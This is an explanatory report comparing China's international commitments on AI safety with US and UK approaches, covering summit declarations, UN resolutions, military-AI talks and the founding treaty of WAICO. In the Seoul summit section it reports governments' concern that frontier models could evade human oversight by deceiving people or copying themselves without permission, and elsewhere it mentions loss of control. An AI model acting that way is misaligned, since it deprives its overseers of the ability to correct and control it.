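# China's international commitments on AI safety, compared with US and UK approaches

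## What counts as an international commitment on AI safety

An international commitment on AI safety is a promise that a government or a company makes to other countries, or in front of them, about how it will develop, test or control artificial intelligence (AI). China, the United States and the United Kingdom have all made such promises since 2023. They include treaties, summit declarations, accounts of what two presidents told each other, company pledges, and plans that one government wrote alone. A government risks far more by ignoring some of these than others, though a headline may call any of them an "agreement". Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a reader of the English version of a Chinese text can mistake what China has promised.

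### Frontier AI and the risks governments name

Most of these promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a journey without separate training for each. The models that a promise about frontier AI covers change as companies build more capable ones.

Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall those copies, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards. This makes pre-release testing (checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it) especially important for open-weight models, because it is the developer's last chance to withhold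 them.

The risks that governments name fall into four broad groups. One is misuse, above all for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a publication of Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a speaker warned that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025.

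Military accidents form a third group. A faulty system might misidentify a target, or one state might mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, a danger that the Tsinghua speaker also raised.

National definitions diverge most on the last group, harmful content. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated a Chinese standard for generative AI that lists more than 30 safety risks. Regulators in many countries would recognise several of them, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. The standard also includes guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history.

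### Five kinds of promise

The table lists five kinds of commitment on AI safety, from firmest to loosest. Only a treaty is sure to create duties under international law. The table ranks the other four by how far a government has publicly committed itself.

| Kind | Whom it binds | What counts as a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that have ratified it, once it is in force | Failing to do what the text requires | Legal responsibility: other parties can demand compliance and take lawful countermeasures, but a court can rule only if the states accept its jurisdiction |
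| Political declaration | The governments that endorse it, politically but not legally | Acting against the text, which is often too general for a clear test | Criticism and lost trust |
| Agreement known from readouts | The two governments, as far as their accounts match | Hard to establish, because there may be no shared text | A quarrel over what the leaders agreed, or an end to the talks |
| Company pledge | The companies that sign, but not their home countries | Falling short of the pledge | Bad publicity, and legal trouble only if the company has also broken some other law, for instance by misleading customers |
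| A government's own proposal | Nobody | Nothing, although critics can point out that the government ignores its own advice | Embarrassment |

A state that signs a treaty normally has to ratify it as well to become a full party, and the treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified. The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 5 September 2024. Neither had ratified it by late October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Of the 21 signatories, only the European Union had ratified, and the convention had no date of entry into force. China had not signed. For now, the United States and the United Kingdom owe little under the convention beyond a signatory's general duty not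 to defeat a treaty's purpose.

A binding agreement can also require little of its members. On 6 November 2026 China's legislature ratified the agreement that founds the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. The one-sentence decision appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV News assured prospective members in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that joining would bring no unnecessary constraints on their AI development. It described the agreement as covering the organisation's purposes, structure, decision procedure and membership, and a state can follow rules on all of these without changing how its companies build AI models.

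Political declarations have less legal force, and governments deliberately word them that way. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department advises negotiators to keep "treaty" and "agreement" out of the title and "shall", "agree" and "undertake" out of the text. It recommends "should" and "intend to" instead, and calling the countries that join "participants" rather than "parties". Such wording suggests that a document is non-binding but doesn't prove it. The department treats some memorandums of understanding as binding, and judges each document more by what the participants jointly intended than by its title. It also warns that other countries' practice may differ from its own.

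The department acknowledges that a non-binding text "may carry significant moral or political weight". Such a text can also go without scrutiny at home, because the British government has no duty to notify Parliament of it, according to UK Parliament's guide to procedure.

Some international commitments on AI safety are not legally binding. One is the US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, which includes the principle of human oversight. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, count 55 countries that have endorsed it. If one of them fielded an AI weapon without human oversight, it would break its commitment, but the declaration would give other states no legal claim against it. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which China endorsed alongside the United States and the United Kingdom, is also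 not legally binding.

Sometimes governments publish no joint text after a meeting, only readouts, which are each government's own account and may differ. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary made the same point, and this match is the best public evidence that the two leaders agreed. The record of the May 2026 summit is weaker. The White House announced that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

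Two governments can describe the same commitment in different terms. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" instead. The two sides mean the same thing, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Someone who read only the American account could easily assume that the dialogue and channel covered only AI more intelligent than people.

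Company pledges do not commit the state where a firm is based. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation for transatlantic dialogue, published ten AI principles after King Charles III had taken up the cause, and several of the largest AI companies signed them. The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Their practical use is that critics can quote them to the companies that signed.

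A government's own proposal ranks lowest as a commitment because no one else has accepted it. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, announced in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, is an example. Such a plan is good evidence of what a government wants but not of what it has bound itself to do. A proposal can still become a firmer commitment. China first promoted WAICO as its own idea, then signed a treaty to found the organisation.

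### Why a domestic law can restrain more than a declaration

Promises between governments seldom apply directly to companies. Governments usually first have to turn them into rules that state who must act, which authority will check compliance and what happens to those who fail. Even a treaty may need this step. The UK Parliament notes that new legislation may be necessary to bring British law into line with an international obligation. A domestic law specifies whom it applies to and who enforces it from the start, whether or not the government has made any international promise.

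The difference between international commitments and domestic law is clearest in China. No declaration China has endorsed lets a foreign government stop a Chinese company from launching a chatbot. Chinese regulators do have some control over the launch, because the provider of a public-facing AI service must first submit it to the authorities with a security assessment, a procedure known as filing.

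Domestic law is not a substitute for an international promise, since the two may have different aims. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, a summary of translations up to December 2025, concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Strictly enforcing such a standard would do little to keep a promise about loss of control over AI. CSET also questions how closely companies will follow the standards while they rush to release new models.

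Some documents that look like regulation are not law. For example, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a technical document of the country's information security standards committee, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

A government can also undo its own rules without other countries' consent. Biden's 2023 executive order on safe and secure AI directed federal agencies to reduce AI risks and to work on international frameworks for managing them. Trump revoked it in 2025, as Camp and Bachman recount, and other countries had no legal standing to object. If the same duties had been in a treaty in force, its other parties would have had grounds for complaint. Domestic law often restrains a government more tightly than a treaty does while it lasts, but a treaty is harder to abandon without consequences.

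Four bodies do much of the regulating, testing and talking in the three countries:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's internet regulator, which receives companies' filings and guided the drafting of Framework 2.0.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence "a pivotal moment for China's frontier AI governance".
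- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that evaluates AI models.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models.

### *Anquan*: one word for safety and security

In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a sharper focus on crime and national security. The change would barely show in Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) is the ordinary word for both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and from a system's own failures, while security means protection from enemies such as hackers, spies and hostile states. *Anquan* covers both meanings, and in official Chinese usage it extends to the security of the state and its political order.

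The Chinese word *anquan* can be correctly translated as either "safety" or "security", so an English translation of a government commitment to strengthen AI *anquan* may not make clear which risks the government has in mind. If the translator writes "AI safety", an American or British reader will probably think of tests for whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or could escape human control. "AI security" suggests protecting models from theft and keeping foreign influence out of the information people see. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that ideas of safe AI elsewhere diverge "in fundamental ways" from China's.

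Official translators switch between "safety" and "security" within a single document. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which the standards committee issued in 2024, uses "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle, "equal emphasis on development and security", where the Chinese has *anquan* in both places. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an English translation of a report from a Chinese state research institute, uses the clumsy but accurate "safety/security" in its title.

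The term *anquan* covers more than censorship. Framework 2.0 deals with loss of control under that heading, while other standards use it for political content. Because the word settles very little, it is sensible to look for the particular risks a text lists and the particular actions it requires. Often there are few of either. For example, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives WAICO's aim as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". "Safe" almost certainly stands for *anquan* here, and the ministry's summary does not specify which dangers it covers.

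A treaty in several languages normally specifies which versions are authentic, and lawyers then have to find a meaning that fits them all. The US State Department advises its negotiators to leave any mention of "equal authenticity" out of non-binding documents. The two governments therefore have no obligation to reconcile their wording in a declaration or a pair of readouts. China can keep promising *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, while the US reads it as "safety" and each believes the other has agreed with it.

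## What China has signed at summits and the United Nations

Governments held four large international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China endorsed the main declaration at every summit except Seoul, where governments made their most specific promises about testing dangerous models. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed every main declaration except the one in Paris. All four declarations are political and have no legal force.

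### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is still the plainest account of the dangers of frontier AI that China, the US and the UK have all endorsed. In it, 28 countries and the European Union recognized the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either deliberate misuse or developers losing control of them. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Because the declaration names specific dangers, China would find it much harder to say later that it had meant something else than if it had endorsed only the word *anquan*.

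The governments' commitments were weaker than their warnings, and none required them to delay the release of a model. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and support an international research network. Each would also develop its own policies, including tools for safety testing. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies that build frontier models, and twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

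On the summit's second day, a smaller group that included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China went further. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the European Union, together with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. Britain had invited fewer governments to that session, so China's absence probably reflects the guest list more than any Chinese objection to testing.

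Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China has played a small but steady part in it. The government nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel that advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. China and the United Kingdom also backed the second edition, in February 2026, but the United States did not. Backing the report doesn't commit a government to any policy, and the report contains no policy recommendations.

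### Seoul, May 2024

The Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the three texts that governments adopted in Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement. The list of countries for each text includes the United States and the United Kingdom but not China.

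The ministers were more precise than the governments at Bletchley had been. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They accepted a role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In the annex, leaders spoke of sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents.

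China attended the summit but did not join any of this. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials, academics and company representatives attended in person, and China took part in the second day's safety discussions. A Chinese company was also among the 16 AI developers that made separate pledges in Seoul.

It is unclear why China is missing from the ministers' list. The language on human rights is unlikely to be the whole reason, because China had accepted similar language at Bletchley and did so again in Paris. External evaluation is a likelier obstacle, since by signing, China would have publicly endorsed outsiders testing its models. There was also a practical difficulty, because the ministers meant to cooperate through AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and China's counterpart, CnAISDA, did not exist until 2025. But Brazil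 and Ireland had also endorsed Bletchley and are missing from the Seoul list, so absence alone doesn't prove that a government objected.

### Paris, February 2025

The positions reversed at the Paris summit, where China signed the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 57 other countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission also signed.

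The statement is mostly about access to AI, open models, energy use and jobs. On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They left out biological weapons, loss of control, catastrophic harm, and the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had meant to have ready by then.

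A spokesman for the prime minister said at the time that Britain had not signed the declaration because it did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", as LBC reported in *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. He denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but had declined to sign because the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

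The United States declined to explain why it did not sign, according to the Law Gazette. The best guide to its reasons is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reports that Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and insisted that AI stay free of "ideological bias". Vance also cautioned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, apparently meaning China. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (GZERO Media, 2025).

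Britain and the United States stayed out for nearly opposite reasons. Britain found the text too thin on security, while Vance objected to too much regulation. China's signature does not mean it had become the most committed of the three to AI safety, because the text contained very little about the risks of frontier models.

### New Delhi, February 2026

All three governments again endorsed the same text in New Delhi. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, and two international organisations as endorsers. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The declaration is dated 19 February, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was released late on the following Saturday, by which time both the US and China had endorsed it.

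The declaration does not contain the word "safety". In the nearest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that enable innovation. They took note of a shared library of technical tools and benchmarks, which they described as voluntary and non-binding. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

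The Trump administration could probably accept the New Delhi declaration after refusing the Paris one because it puts no pressure on countries to regulate, and its endorsers promised to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its earlier objections to the Paris text's vagueness and its treatment of national security. The New Delhi text is vaguer, and on national security it contains only a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

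The summit statements became less specific as more countries signed them. Governments named catastrophic risks at Bletchley, and a smaller group without China planned to set risk thresholds in Seoul. In New Delhi, more than three times as many countries agreed to a text that required almost nothing of companies training frontier models.

### Resolutions and new bodies at the United Nations

China has long favoured the United Nations (UN) as the place to discuss AI. Every state has a seat there, so China does not need an invitation from a Western host. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and one by China. Neither is legally binding.

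The United States led the first resolution, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024. The resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, urged states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. In the Seoul Declaration two months later, the leaders credited the resolution with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards".

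On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, again by consensus and with the United States as a co-sponsor. In UN usage, capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire their own skills, computing power and institutions. The resolution also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. That wording suits China's campaign against American chip controls, but it did not oblige the United States to lift any of them.

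In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad UN agreement on digital technology that is also non-binding. In it they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set out how both would work and limited them to non-military AI.

China supported both bodies, but American support fell away after the change of administration. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026, 117 countries, including China and the United Kingdom, voted in the Assembly to approve the panel's members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

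China has supported the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, including two from China and two from the United States. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

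The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 UN member states were invited. The United States sent working-level officials, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. Before the meeting, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priorities are close to those in China's own resolution, which helps explain why China finds the UN a comfortable setting.

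Tanner and colleagues describe a later discussion in which some participants saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. The dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

China has had little need to resist the UN texts on civilian AI, because none of them requires a state to test models, publish results or admit inspectors. It has objected to rules made by groups it does not belong to, and that objection also led it to found the organisation WAICO in Shanghai. It has been more guarded about military AI, where a promise could limit its own armed forces.

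### The G20 and APEC in 2026

The United States chaired the G20, a group of large economies, in 2026 and used the post to promote its view of technology policy. Ministers agreed an innovation statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all 20 countries had accepted it, according to IANS (2026). But that same week China accepted only part of a separate statement by finance ministers because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex reported in *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

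In the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement, ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while taking part in international discussions. They recommended using existing sector-specific rules where possible and adding new regulation only for problems those rules cannot address. They affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage on using AI to compare technical standards.

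China can cite the sentence on sovereignty against foreign criticism of its approval system, and the United States can cite it against any global regulator. Neither country has to explain its domestic rules to the other. The sentence is less helpful to anyone who wants common tests for frontier models, including some of the officials who will prepare Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Ministers also agreed to look at "unnecessary" trade barriers, including forced technology transfer and rules that keep data inside a country. The United States has complained for years about China's use of both. China could accept the passage because each government decides for itself which of its barriers are unnecessary.

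The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies, including China and the United States but not the United Kingdom. Its commitments are voluntary and its members decide by consensus. APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 at their meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea (APEC, 2025). The initiative opens with AI's potential for growth, productivity and resilience. China chaired the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November 2026, and wanted practical results on AI from it, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders' Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026).

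On 19 November, APEC leaders adopted a general text, the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (Xinhua, 2026), and a separate technology statement, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (People's Daily, 2026). As its title suggests, the technology statement is about jobs and growth. It belongs with the economic declarations of New Delhi and Chapel Hill, and it does not replace what governments said about catastrophic risk at Bletchley.

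### Military AI

None of the four summit declarations covers weapons. A note at the start of the Paris text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Governments have discussed military uses at a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

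China endorsed the statement from the first of three international summits on military AI, but not those from the next two. In The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States, the United Kingdom and dozens of others in a short "call to action" on responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported a set of principles on matters such as chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The United Kingdom supported them, but China and the United States did not.

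The Seoul blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. Two months after China declined to endorse the blueprint, Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima wording is narrower because it does not cover systems that gather and sort information for the people who decide. China may have objected to the blueprint's broader wording or to something else in it, or it may have preferred to deal with Washington directly. The last explanation gained some support in November 2026, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

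The only process so far that could produce a binding text on AI weapons is under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. China supports using the treaty to ban autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable, but in a 2022 paper it defined these so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would do little to restrict China.

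Even a modest treaty now looks distant. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date.

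### The texts side by side

The table lists the main texts by date. "Consensus" means the General Assembly adopted the text without a vote, so no government formally opposed it. This is a weaker sign of support than a signature.

| Text | Date | Legal force | China | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Political declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
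| Bletchley statement on safety testing | November 2023 | Summary by the chair, not binding | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (US-led) | March 2024 | Recommendation | Consensus, co-sponsor | Consensus, lead sponsor | Consensus |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | May 2024 | Political declaration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Political declaration | No | Yes | Yes |
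| UN resolution on AI capacity-building (China-led) | July 2024 | Recommendation | Consensus, lead sponsor | Consensus, co-sponsor | Consensus |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | Political declaration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Political commitment, not binding | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Political declaration | Yes | No | No |
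| UN resolution 79/325 on the panel and dialogue | August 2025 | Sets up UN bodies, with no duties on how states govern AI | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña | February 2026 | Political declaration | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Political declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement | September 2026 | Political declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
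| APEC statement on technology, Shenzhen | November 2026 | Political declaration | Yes | Yes | Not a member |

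## China's own proposals and the organisation it founded in Shanghai

Other governments hosted the summits where China endorsed AI declarations, and they led the drafting. China has set out its own view in two proposals, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, and then in the founding agreement of WAICO. Both proposals cover safety testing but are not binding. The agreement will bind the states that ratify it, and their clearest duty under it is to pay an annual contribution.

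### Why China wants the UN in charge

Companies in a few countries build the most capable models, and most other states can only buy or download them. China argues that if the same few countries also write the rules, they can write them to keep their lead, leaving other countries without a say. It therefore wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, since every state has an equal vote in the General Assembly.

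This argument for equality covers access to technology as well as votes. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that developing and governing AI should be a global effort, and he objected to the "overstretching" of national security, as Ng and Chan reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026). He almost certainly meant American limits on chip sales. Chinese officials see being left without AI as a harm in itself, so they treat development as a goal alongside safety and distrust safety rules that would slow poorer countries down.

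Sovereignty is the other main principle. In the 2023 Initiative, China asks AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes using AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs. A government worried about foreign chatbots influencing its voters could find that attractive. The principle also protects China's controls on what chatbots may tell users, because it leaves each state to judge its own system.

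Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, that China's growing economic power strains its claim to speak for developing countries. Costigan also doubts that China would put diversity ahead of its political preferences, and cites Taiwan, which is building a language model on Taiwanese data to depend less on Chinese models.

### The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

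Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is a short list of principles. It calls for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", for developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and for countries to work together to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and organised criminals. It does not specify who would run the tests, how the risk levels would be defined, or what would happen to a model that failed.

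China also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it supported discussions within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI.

The annual conference in Shanghai then became China's main venue for presenting these ideas. According to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), the event began in 2018 as an outgrowth of domestic industrial policy and gradually became a platform for China's international ambitions. The 2024 conference issued a Shanghai Declaration on developing AI, keeping it safe and improving its governance. The Action Plan followed in 2025.

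*China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Xinhua, has 13 points and describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Most of the points concern ways of spreading that good, such as digital infrastructure, data, industrial uses and help for poorer countries. One point is devoted to safety. In it, China proposes prompt risk assessments, different treatment for different levels of risk, a system for testing and evaluating risks, shared information about threats, and emergency response. It also suggests making AI services traceable to deter misuse.

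These proposals are more practical than the Initiative's, particularly the sharing of threat information, which governments could start without agreeing on a definition of dangerous AI. The plan is weaker on human control, with only a general principle that AI should be safe and controllable, whereas the Initiative has a sentence addressed to developers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, described the safety proposals as detailed but said it was unclear how they would be implemented. The plan has no deadlines and gives no institution the job of carrying it out.

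Chinese agencies issued two more documents around the July 2026 conference. In a plan for cooperation on AI development, the state planning commission promised scientific public goods for the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). The internet regulator published an initiative on governing AI agents, which Costigan notes has a section on "respecting diverse governance models".

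### What the WAICO agreement contains

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony a year later. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes:

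- to develop and apply AI in a way that puts people first and makes it available to all;
- to expand international cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment;
- to narrow the gap in access between countries;
- to address the risks of AI together, while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI".

Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help countries build their skills, and encourage open-source development. It is also to coordinate members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards, support the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organisations.

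The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can set up further bodies and admit non-members as observers. Its full sessions require two-thirds of the members to attend. It tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort to do so fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

Under those thresholds, fewer than half the members could carry a decision. If all 29 original signatories joined, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes would be enough. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.) Magliveras describes no veto for China and no extra weight for its vote, so on paper the other members could outvote it.

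The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, which lets WAICO start quickly, but Magliveras points out that a three-member organisation would be odd. Two members would make a quorum, and if one abstained, the other might be able to decide alone. The order of ratification also matters because the Council will adopt the rules of procedure, set the contributions and approve later applicants. China has already ratified, so if most signatories are slow to do so, China and a few early partners could settle these matters before the others join.

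Members will pay according to a scale adapted from the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN postal agency, which has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also charge for projects and accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve such gifts, and they may not distort the organisation's purposes. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

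None of the articles that Magliveras describes requires a member to test a model, report an incident, or stop a company from releasing something dangerous. Reducing risk is a purpose of the organisation rather than a duty on its members, so the Council can take up the subject, but nobody has grounds to complain if a member fails to act. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could one day produce binding principles on AI without a new treaty, but the functions in Article 3, which include building consensus and sharing good practice, suggest something less binding.

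### Who signed and who stayed out

The table follows the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report by a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the dates of the later signatures.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
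|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

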